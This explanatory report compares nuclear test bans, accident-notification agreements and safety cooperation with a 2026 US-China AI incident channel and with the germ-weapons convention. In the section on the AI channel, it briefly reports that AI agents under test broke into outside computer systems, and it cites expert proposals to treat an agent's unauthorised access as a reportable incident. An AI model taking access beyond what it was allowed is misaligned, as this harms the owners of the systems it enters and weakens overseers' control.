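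The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. American doctors blamed an infection and his many transfusions, while the National Security Archive describes liver disease that radiation may have made worse. The United States paid his widow about $2,800 and, in January 1955, Japan $2 million for losses from Bravo and other tests.

### From a protest to a standstill

On 2 April 1954 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests, even before the great powers agreed on disarmament. Later that month the Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to end testing near their homes, or at least to take all possible precautions and pay for what they had lost. The United States conceded that their suggestions were reasonable but said the tests served general peace and security.

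On 30 April, the American military chiefs rejected a testing standstill. They thought the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons, and that a standstill would let the Soviet Union catch up by breaking or abandoning the agreement. They did not deny the danger from fallout, but they valued the lead more. The Castle series continued until the middle of May, with five more explosions, and each one at Bikini added some contamination to Rongelap. The Navy responded mainly by enlarging the danger zone tenfold, to 570,000 square miles.

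Nehru's proposal still meant that governments could discuss a halt to testing separately, where before they had treated it as one part of a general disarmament agreement. Public concern grew as scientists found strontium-90, a product of nuclear explosions that the body treats like calcium, in milk and in children's teeth. This fallout came from many tests, and it gave people far from any test site a personal reason to want a ban.

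The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would suspend nuclear testing, just after finishing a test series. The United States and Britain agreed to stop at the end of October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. All three rushed to finish their experiments first, and the United States set off 77 explosions in 1958, more than in the previous two years combined. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, and then none of the three tested for almost three years. Each had publicly said it would not test as long as the others didn't, but they had no treaty or inspectors.

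France, which had not promised to stop testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than fifty tests in little over two months. That must have taken long preparation, so the American chiefs had been right that a state could get ready to test again while its rivals waited. But during the three-year pause, no American, British or Soviet test put fallout into the air.

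The new Soviet series included the largest nuclear explosion in history, 50 megatons, on 30 October 1961. It spread far less fallout than its size would suggest because the fireball never touched the ground. But the Soviet explosions of 1961 and 1962 were so large that they still produced much of the worldwide fallout that researchers later measured in the Marshall Islands. The United States also resumed atmospheric testing in April 1962.

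### Was fallout the cause of the 1963 treaty?

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The National Security Archive connects the Bravo test to this treaty through the testing moratorium. The connection is real, but the treaty came nine years after Bravo, which is a long time for one accident to take effect.

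The sequence of offers suggests that something besides fallout mattered. The Soviet Union refused President Eisenhower's 1959 proposal to ban atmospheric tests. It also refused the partial ban without inspections that the United States and Britain offered in August 1962. Fallout was already a public concern both times, so it alone cannot explain why the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted much the same bargain in July 1963.

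The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had shown President Kennedy and Khrushchev how close they could come to war, and both wanted an agreement that would show they could deal with each other. Within two months, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy with an offer on inspections. The Soviet Union was also quarrelling openly with China, which opposed the treaty, and this gave Khrushchev another reason to improve relations with the West.

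The wish to stop more countries from getting the bomb mattered too. In March 1963 Kennedy said he feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Presenting the treaty on television in July, he gave four reasons for it: less tension, less fallout, fewer nuclear states and a slower arms race. A country that cannot test in the open has to learn to test underground, which is harder and more expensive. But this was a weak barrier, because the countries Kennedy worried about most could refuse to sign. France and China did, and China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964.

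Fallout probably explains why a test ban had so much public support and why the ban began with atmospheric tests. Without Bravo and the later fallout, Kennedy and Khrushchev might well have looked for some other agreement to mark the end of the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis better explains the timing of the ban, because the fallout might otherwise have continued for several more years.

### Three inspections or seven

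Both governments had said they wanted to ban all tests, including those underground, but an underground ban was hard to verify. Instruments abroad could pick up the shaking from a small underground explosion, but in the early 1960s seismologists could not always tell it from an earthquake. Inspectors would have to visit some of the places where the ground had shaken and look for radioactivity or signs of drilling.

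By early 1963 Khrushchev was offering up to three such inspections a year. The United States, which had once asked for about twenty, wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. Khrushchev feared that inspectors would spy, and he had gone as far as three because he thought the Americans had hinted that this would be enough. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to vote for any treaty, and opponents would have used every undetectable test as an argument against it.

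The number of inspections became the symbol of the dispute, but the two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, including how large an area each could cover. They might therefore have failed to reach an agreement even if they had settled on five.

Critics of a complete ban also argued that a country could hide a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. An explosion in a tight hole crushes the surrounding rock and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the gas spreads out first and pushes on the walls more gently, so the signal is much weaker. Seismologists call this decoupling. An American experiment in a salt cavity in Mississippi in 1966 reduced the signal about seventyfold, but the explosion was less than half a kiloton. To hide a larger test, a country would have to dig a far bigger cavity, remove the rock without attracting attention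 and keep the radioactive gas from leaking. Supporters of the ban stressed these difficulties. Governments also have to decide how much doubt a verification system may leave when they try to limit the development of other technologies.

Leaving out underground tests meant the treaty needed no inspectors, because each side could detect explosions in the air from outside the other's territory by collecting radioactive particles and listening for pressure waves. The exemption also suited the weapons laboratories. The American military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the United States kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests, and Kennedy promised the Senate that it would.

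Governments' motives are hard to infer from the treaty's text. A government worried only about fallout would have banned tests in the air and allowed them underground. So would a government that cared only about verification, or one that wanted to please the public without slowing its weapons programme.

### What the treaty stopped

The two largest testers kept going after 1963 and in fact tested more. These approximate totals exclude the two bombs dropped on Japan in 1945:

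| | Tests to the end of 1962 | Tests from 1963 onwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 300 | 730 | 1,030 |
| Soviet Union | 220 | 495 | 715 |

Nearly all the tests in the second column took place underground. Neither superpower deliberately tested a weapon in the open air again. France continued until 1974 and China until 1980, so new fallout did not stop completely, but it dropped steeply from its peak in the early 1960s. Meanwhile the laboratories designed smaller warheads for missiles, including missiles that could carry several each. The treaty removed most of the harm that testing did to other countries, which reduced much of the public pressure for a complete ban.

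Underground tests could still leak, so the treaty prohibits any underground explosion that causes radioactive debris "to be present outside the territorial limits" of the country that conducts it. Under the English text, even a trace of debris across the border might be a violation. The Russian text is closer in meaning to fallout coming down, which suggests a larger amount. The treaty set no measurable limit and created no organisation to decide such cases. When debris from a Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan reached Japan in January 1965, the United States asked for an explanation. The Soviet Union replied that the amount was insignificant, and the Americans dropped the matter.

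The worst known American leak under the treaty happened on 18 December 1970. Engineers in Nevada had buried a 10-kiloton device called Baneberry about 900 feet down. The ground held more wet clay than they had realised, and a few minutes after the explosion a crack opened at the surface. Radioactive gas and dust poured out for hours and rose thousands of feet. About 900 workers had to leave a nearby camp, and 86 of them were contaminated.

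An accident violated the clause only if debris crossed a border. The clause did not cover the workers or anyone else inside the United States. A large country with a remote test site could therefore have a serious accident without breaking the treaty, while a small country might break it with a minor leak.

The Atomic Energy Commission stopped testing for about six months after Baneberry, studied what had gone wrong and tightened its review of each site's geology. Together, all American underground tests from 1971 to 1988 released less than a hundredth of the radioactivity that escaped from Baneberry. The treaty and the anger of people living downwind both gave the United States a reason to keep debris underground. But the improvement came from American engineers examining their own failure, without foreign inspectors.

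### Do safe weapons need tests?

Test accidents provided the first popular argument for a test ban. Weapons designers countered that they needed tests to prevent accidents with finished weapons.

An implosion bomb contains a ball or shell of plutonium surrounded by high explosive, which has to detonate at several points almost simultaneously to squeeze the plutonium evenly. In a fire or an aircraft crash, the explosive may go off at a single point instead. A bomb is "one-point safe" if such a detonation produces practically no nuclear explosion. The American standard, adopted in 1968, allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

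Calculations in the 1950s could not show for certain whether a design met such a standard, so designers tested real bombs by setting off the explosive at a single point. Shortly before the moratorium, they discovered that some designs might not meet it. With tests suspended, Los Alamos turned to "hydronuclear" experiments. The scientists replaced most of the plutonium or uranium in a device with a material that does not fission easily, set off the explosive at one point underground and measured the neutrons. They repeated this with slightly more nuclear material each time until they could tell how the complete weapon would behave. They did about three dozen of these experiments in 1960 and 1961. The nuclear energy released was tiny compared with that of the chemical explosive, and Eisenhower's government decided that the experiments were not weapons tests.

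Two later bomber crashes, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and at Thule in 1968, showed why the work mattered. In both accidents, conventional explosive in some of the hydrogen bombs detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

In 1990 a panel of three physicists under Sidney Drell reported to Congress on the safety of the American arsenal. Better computer models had shown that some weapons were less safe than their designers had believed. The panel was particularly concerned about the Trident submarine missile, whose warheads sit close to the rocket fuel of the third stage. It recommended explosives that are much harder to set off by accident, plutonium cores that can withstand a fire, and modern electrical locks against unintended detonation. Many weapons lacked one or more of these features, and adding them might mean changing designs that had already passed their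 tests.

Congress took up this argument in a law of October 1992. The law suspended American tests for nine months, then allowed at most 15 until September 1996, chiefly to check that new safety features worked. A few of these tests could check reliability, and Britain could use some of them. After September 1996, the United States could not test unless another country did. President Clinton extended the suspension in 1993, and the United States carried out none of the 15. Its last nuclear test was on 23 September 1992.

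Safety justified only a small number of tests for a limited time, since a design with a new explosive or core may need a test. The United States classed fewer than a tenth of its explosions as safety experiments, and it could also improve safety without testing, by retiring old weapons or keeping them off aircraft. Drell himself did not think safety ruled out a ban. In 1995 he led a group of scientists who advised the government that it could maintain its existing weapons without nuclear explosions, and Clinton then decided to seek a ban with no exception for small explosions.

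### The complete ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature on 24 September 1996. It forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", in any environment and of any size. The United States reads this as a zero-yield rule. Hydronuclear experiments like those of 1960 would break it because they start a briefly self-sustaining chain reaction. A laboratory may still blow up a small amount of plutonium with chemical explosive if no such reaction occurs. The two kinds of experiment can be almost impossible to tell apart from a distance.

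The question of inspections had become much easier by then. Daley notes that an international Group of Scientific Experts had spent two decades developing and testing methods of seismic monitoring before the treaty was ready. The treaty provides for a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which record ground shaking, sound waves in air and water, and radioactive particles and gases. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure by this network. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. The treaty would also let inspectors visit suspicious sites without the old annual quota, but only once it is in force.

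Thirty years after the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature, it is still not in force. All 44 countries that had nuclear reactors and took part in the final negotiations must ratify it first. The American Senate voted against it in 1999, when opponents argued that small tests could escape detection and that the United States might need to test its arsenal again. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have also signed but not ratified it, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to be on the same footing as the United States.

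In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered American nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the tests under discussion would not involve nuclear explosions.

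## How did nuclear rivals cooperate on safety?

The test bans limited what governments could do with their weapons. Other agreements required rivals only to warn each other of certain accidents. In a few cases, one nuclear power also helped another make its weapons safer.

### A line for emergencies

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters to Kennedy took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full through the American embassy in Moscow. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link for emergencies. The link used teleprinters rather than telephones, connected by cable with a radio circuit in reserve. Written messages gave translators time to work carefully and leaders time to think.

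The 1963 hotline memorandum made each government responsible for keeping its end of the line working and for getting messages to its leader promptly, but it did not require either government to send any. When Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty* during the June 1967 war, President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying to the ship. Soviet forces in the area might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

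A hotline also works only if the other side answers. The United States and China agreed on a direct line between their defence ministries in 2008. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

### What the 1971 agreement covers

The two superpowers added duties to report in the Accident Measures Agreement, which they signed on 30 September 1971. It has no end date, and its main duties are these:

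- Each side maintains and improves, as it thinks necessary, its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons.
- Each immediately reports any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if the incident could create a risk of nuclear war. The weapon's owner must also try to make it harmless or destroy it.
- Each immediately reports unidentified objects that its missile warning systems detect, and signs of interference with those systems, again if there could be a risk of nuclear war.
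- Each announces planned missile launches in advance if the missiles will fly beyond its own territory towards the other country.
- In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each tries to act in a way that the other will not misinterpret, and may ask for information.

Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline, and the parties can hold consultations about how the agreement is working.

The two duties to report incidents apply only if there could be a risk of nuclear war, and each government judges that for itself. A state therefore doesn't have to report an accident that poisons people but creates no such risk. In September 1957 a tank of waste from plutonium production exploded at the Mayak plant in the Urals and contaminated thousands of square miles. The Soviet government kept this secret for three decades. The 1971 agreement would not have required it to report the accident, because no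 weapon was involved and nobody abroad could have mistaken the explosion for an attack. Only the rule on missile launches deals directly with testing, and its purpose is to keep a test from being mistaken for an attack rather than to protect people below.

Two American bomber accidents show the agreement's limits. On 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in southern Spain, and four hydrogen bombs fell. Two of them scattered plutonium over farmland. Another landed in the sea, where the Navy took about eighty days to recover it, and the United States waited some six weeks before publicly admitting that a bomb was missing. American crews shipped away about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. If the agreement had existed then, American officials could have argued that an accident over a Spanish village was unlikely to start a nuclear war, and that they therefore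 did not have to report it to Moscow. They would have had no obligations to Spain under the agreement, since Spain was not a party.

The crash at Thule in January 1968 fits the 1971 rule much better, because the bomber came down on sea ice only about seven miles from the early-warning base. A quick message from Washington to Moscow could have been very valuable. But the plutonium contaminated Greenland, which Denmark governed. Denmark publicly refused to have nuclear weapons on its territory, and it had no right to a report under the agreement either. Soon after the crash, the United States stopped its routine flights with armed nuclear bombers, which did more to prevent another such accident than any duty to report one.

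In a later, broader agreement, India and Pakistan promised in 2007 to notify each other immediately of nuclear weapons accidents that could cause radioactive fallout harmful to both sides or lead to nuclear war. The agreement does not cover other weapons, such as the unarmed cruise missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in March 2022. India took two days to publicly acknowledge the launch.

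### The duty to notify after Chernobyl

On the morning of 28 April 1986, contamination on a worker's shoes set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden. A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine had exploded two days before, but the Soviet government did not announce it until the evening of the 28th. Five months later, governments meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

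The duty to notify here depends on possible harm abroad, not on the risk of war. A state must give notice if an accident has released, or will probably release, radioactive material that may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. It must tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where, and then supply further details as they become available, including the likely cause, the composition of the release and the weather.

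The 1986 convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", along with fuel plants, radioactive waste and various uses of radioactive materials, but not nuclear weapons. A separate article says that states *may* report other nuclear accidents, and the five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would voluntarily use it to report accidents with weapons and weapons tests. If an accident with an unfinished weapon contaminated a neighbouring country without creating a risk of war, neither the 1971 agreement nor the convention would clearly require the responsible government to report it.

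### A prototype that failed: Nyonoksa, 2019

On 8 August 2019, an explosion killed at least five people at a Russian naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea. Russia's defence ministry said a liquid-fuelled rocket engine had exploded and no harmful substances had escaped. On its website, the nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise in radiation, then removed the notice. Two days after the explosion, the state nuclear company Rosatom said five of its staff had died while working on an "isotope power source" for a rocket engine.

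Russia's weather service later confirmed that radiation in Severodvinsk had briefly reached between four and sixteen times the normal level. On 26 August it reported finding isotopes that included strontium-91 and barium-139. These form when atoms split and mostly decay within hours, so a reactor is a much better explanation than the isotope source Rosatom described, which would produce heat from the slow decay of material made long before.

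Four stations of the test-ban monitoring network detected the explosion through ground shaking and low-frequency sound. Their data could show when and roughly where it happened, but not what had exploded. Data from the network's air filters might have helped identify it, but the two Russian filter stations closest to the site, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data on 10 August, and two others stopped a few days later. Russian officials said that sending the data was voluntary, which was correct because the test-ban treaty is not in force. In the following days, Norway found a trace of radioactive iodine near the border but could not determine its source.

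In October 2019 an American diplomat told a United Nations committee that the United States had determined that the accident was caused by a nuclear reaction, which occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the seabed, where it had lain since a failed test the previous year. Most outside analysts also suspect this missile, the Burevestnik, which uses a small reactor to fly very long distances. Satellite images had shown launch equipment at Nyonoksa like that at an earlier Burevestnik test site, and a ship that carries nuclear fuel was off the coast on the day of the accident. President Putin said that the dead had been working on an advanced weapon, but Russia has not named it. The isotopes make it very likely that a reactor was involved. The link to the Burevestnik is probable but less certain, because it rests on circumstantial evidence and on an American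 finding whose basis remains secret.

The accident shows that neither agreement requires much when a prototype fails. The 1971 duty probably did not apply, because the explosion involved a reactor rather than a nuclear weapon and nobody seems to have feared a war. The 1986 convention does cover reactors, even military ones, but Russia could argue that too little radioactivity had crossed the border to matter. Even staff at the Arkhangelsk hospital that treated some of the injured complained that nobody had told them the patients were contaminated. Foreign governments got most of their information from instruments, satellites and the Russian weather service. Russia continued the programme, and in October 2025 it claimed that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres.

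### Sharing the locks

Warnings help only after something has gone wrong, but nuclear powers have also shared technology that prevents problems. The best-known example is the permissive action link, a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. Without the right code, part of the arming system stays disconnected and the weapon cannot produce a nuclear explosion. The soldiers who look after the weapon don't have the code, and their superiors send it only with an order to use the weapon. More advanced versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts, and designers put the lock deep inside the weapon so that a thief can't wire around it.

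These locks protect more against unauthorized use than against accidents. They would not have stopped plutonium from contaminating the fields at Palomares, where the conventional explosive detonated on impact. The less sensitive explosives that Drell's panel recommended address that danger.

President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, after members of Congress had found allied aircraft there carrying American bombs under very light guard. His officials wanted the Soviet Union to adopt something similar, because a Soviet officer acting without orders could also start a war. The Americans shared mainly the idea and the reasons for it, in a public speech and through private contacts, and it is hard to know how much this changed Soviet weapons. Trager's statement that the United States developed the technology and "shared it with the Soviet Union" is therefore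 a little too simple.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines when nuclear rivals succeed in sharing safety technology in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He compares American dealings with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s with later attempts involving Russia, China and Pakistan. Ding argues that success depends on both political will and how complicated the technology is. A government can describe a simple safeguard in a speech, and the other side's engineers can build their own. A complicated safeguard has to fit a particular warhead and depends on know-how that people learn by working together, so the two countries' scientists need long and close contact, which requires a good deal of trust.

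Cooperation with Russia in the 1990s was the most successful of the later cases. American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992, and a 1994 agreement let them exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. American and Chinese laboratories also began to work together in the mid-1990s, mostly on guarding nuclear material. That work had collapsed by 1999 amid American accusations that China had stolen warhead designs, and the United States never gave China its advanced locks. The United States spent almost $100 million on training and equipment for Pakistan after 2001, according to a 2007 *New York Times* report, but again withheld the locks. American lawyers worried that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade the transfer, and Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch.

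Sharing safety technology with a rival is risky because the best locks are part of the warhead, so an expert who explains one may reveal how the warhead works or how to defeat the lock. Help with safety can also grow into help with design. Starting in the 1970s, American experts listened to French designers describe their plans and told them when they were on the wrong track. Richard Ullman, who revealed this arrangement in *Foreign Policy* in 1989, reported that it extended to the warheads themselves. The United States could accept this outcome with France, an ally, but would hardly accept it with a rival. Sharing only the general idea of a safeguard avoids most of this danger but helps less.

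Critics can also object that a safer weapon is easier to deploy. A government that trusts its safeguards may keep more weapons on alert. The locks made it more acceptable in Congress to leave thousands of American weapons in Europe, which may have prolonged the deployment but did not cause it, because the weapons were there before the locks. The objection is stronger for a weapon still under development, because a government might abandon it if nobody could make it safe, and a rival that supplies the missing safeguard removes that reason to stop.

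### The US-China channel of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a warning channel for AI, after AI agents being tested that summer had broken into outside computer systems. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had proposed the channel to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The meeting was part of the two countries' trade talks, and China's commerce ministry said those talks included their first dialogue on AI, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

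The two governments announced the result separately, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House said the countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be "in November 2026". Both also announced a "bilateral communication channel", for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one.

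"Superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people at almost everything. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the US and Chinese governments probably mean the same thing. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two governments had agreed on the American term. The Chinese text does not use it, however, and either side could use that difference to avoid reporting an accident.

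A bigger gap is that neither text defines an "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Staffing can matter as much as the wording of an agreement. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews, and their alarm reached President Yeltsin.

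Experts who spoke to VOA, the American government's broadcaster, suggested several triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely one was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks. She wanted both leaders told quickly if an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons.

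Triolo's trigger would produce earlier warnings than Chan's, but also many more of them, and each would reveal something about a company's systems and security to a competitor. Chan's would be easier to agree on, though the warning might come after the damage. Triolo also noted that both governments would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a government may not know what has happened inside a private company, whereas an air force knows when it has lost a bomber.

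### Did the November exchange take place?

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. This would resemble the simpler kind of sharing Ding describes, since a country can explain how it tests a model without handing over the model.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human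 control of military SI*.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan, reported that both sides had confirmed the dialogue for later in the month, on 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as set for that month. It is unclear whether it took place. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen might count as an exchange, but it was not a working session on how the channel should operate.

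Military talks were also moving slowly. In early December the two armed forces still had not finished a memorandum on preventing accidents, partly because officials in Washington disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

### Clause by clause

The public record of the AI arrangement is much thinner than the 1971 agreement:

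| Subject | 1971 agreement | US-China arrangement, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards at home | Each side maintains and improves its own | No duty; Bessent expected an exchange of testing practices |
| Reporting one's own accident | Immediately, if a possible nuclear detonation could create a risk of nuclear war | A channel for "incidents", with no published duty or threshold |
| Limiting the damage | The owner tries to make the weapon harmless or destroy it | Nothing |
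| Unexplained warnings | Immediate report of unidentified objects or interference, if there is a risk of nuclear war | Nothing |
| Notice of tests | Advance notice of missile launches towards the other country | Nothing |
| Avoiding misunderstanding | Each acts to avoid misinterpretation and may ask for information | A stated aim of the dialogue, according to Bessent |
| Means of communication | Mainly the hotline | A new channel; its staff and procedures are not public |
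| Further talks | Consultations when both sides agree | A dialogue, with the next exchange due in November 2026 |
| Legal form | A signed agreement of unlimited duration | Separate announcements by the two governments |

The dialogue is firmer than its 1971 counterpart in one respect, because it had a date. Its most serious gap for development accidents is probably the lack of a rule on tests. A missile launch is a single event that a government can announce a day ahead, but an AI company may run tests all the time. The two governments would have to decide which tests are dangerous enough to mention, and each could infer the other's progress from a list of those tests.

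The AI channel could still become broader than the 1971 agreement, because neither government has limited it to incidents that might start a war. A rule like Triolo's would cover accidents in a laboratory's own tests, which the 1971 agreement did not cover. For now, the channel is closer to the 1963 hotline, which also did not require either side to send a message. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on what they had to report until 1971.

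## What do germ weapons and satellite-destroying tests add?

Other governments could measure the fallout from a nuclear test and usually knew who had caused it. An outbreak caused by a germ that escaped from a laboratory can look natural, and it may keep spreading from person to person. Missile tests that destroy satellites are the easiest of the three to observe, because radar operators in several countries can track the fragments for years.

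### What the 1972 convention forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons. This ban applies at an earlier stage of development than the nuclear test bans, under which laboratories could design any bomb as long as they did not explode it.

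The convention doesn't forbid research, however, and its ban depends on purpose. A state may keep dangerous germs if their type and amount are justified by medicine, defence or another peaceful use. Scientists testing a vaccine against anthrax need anthrax, and they may have to spray it at animals. Someone designing a weapon could learn a lot from the same experiment.

The convention also has no rules on laboratory safety. If a germ escapes from a permitted vaccine laboratory, the government has not broken the convention. Members must help a country endangered by a violation, but the convention does not mention accidents.

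No inspectors check any of this. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted down its proposal for an inquiry. In 1986 members also agreed to report every year on their laboratories and on unusual outbreaks, but many do not.

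In 1972 the Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory, so the United States settled for a germ weapons treaty without them. It had already given up its own germ weapons in 1969, partly because officials saw little use for them in a country with nuclear weapons. Later talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, and partly to the equipment, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon. An inspector might learn a drug company's secrets and still not know what the plant would make the following month.

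### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began to die of anthrax, a disease mainly of grazing animals. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports 66 deaths and 11 survivors. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports at least 68 deaths, the number of names on an official list. Meselson's group removed three of those names because tissue samples did not support the diagnosis, and added one unidentified man.

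Soviet officials said the victims had eaten or handled meat from sick animals. Posters warned people about uninspected meat, and officials at checkpoints south of the city confiscated and burned it. The KGB, the Soviet security service, took away the hospital records. Fire brigades also washed buildings and trees, which made little sense if the danger was in the meat.

A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed the first report abroad that October. American analysts then went back to satellite pictures from the spring and noticed roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, and the Soviet news agency replied that the Americans were trying to spur the arms race. Foreigners could not visit Sverdlovsk, so the dispute lasted more than a decade. The Central Intelligence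 Agency (CIA) had shown its evidence to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, who doubted it. As late as 1989 he told the Senate that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

He changed his mind after he was able to go there in 1992 and 1993. His team interviewed families and read gravestones. Russian pathologists had kept notes on 42 autopsies, which showed that the victims had inhaled the germ. The team then mapped where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow strip running about 4 kilometres south from Compound 19. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

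The team worked out the date from five patients who were army reservists. They lived and worked outside the strip but had attended classes inside it, starting on the morning of Monday 2 April. Weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever in that direction during the rest of the month. The team concluded that the anthrax had escaped from Compound 19 on 2 April. The evidence is strong because the addresses, the dead animals and the weather records are all consistent, and no Soviet official could have arranged all of them.

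Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. As president of Russia, he told President George H. W. Bush privately in February 1992 that the outbreak had been an accident at a germ-warfare installation. In May a newspaper quoted him saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". People from the Soviet programme later said that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter in a vent. The Russian defence ministry never fully accepted this, and one of its generals denied it again in 1998.

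Experts still disagreed about how much anthrax had escaped. Meselson and colleagues estimated between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, a wide range because they were uncertain how many spores it takes to kill someone. William Patrick, a veteran of the American germ-weapons programme, thought this absurdly low, and American intelligence analysts argued that pounds had escaped. The quantity mattered because a gram might have come from defensive research, which the convention allows, whereas pounds would point to a weapons factory. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme who had moved to the United States, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. His account and Yeltsin's make a violation very likely, but the pattern of deaths could not prove it.

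After the accident, the Soviet Union continued the programme and moved production to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, where scientists made a strain three times as lethal. Rival governments had learned roughly as much from the 66 deaths as they might have from an inspector, but Russia did not admit it until thirteen years after the accident.

### The influenza virus of 1977

Anthrax does not normally pass between people, so the harm at Sverdlovsk was limited to the area where the wind carried the spores. But an influenza virus that appeared two years earlier spread from person to person around the world.

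The virus was a type of influenza called H1N1, which had stopped circulating in humans in 1957. Chinese laboratories isolated it in May and June 1977, and it reached the Soviet Union by November. It mostly affected people under about 20, who were too young to have been exposed to H1N1 before. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* describes how its genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950. Influenza viruses change constantly as they spread, and 27 years of infecting people or animals should have made this one quite different, so it had most likely been in a freezer during that time.

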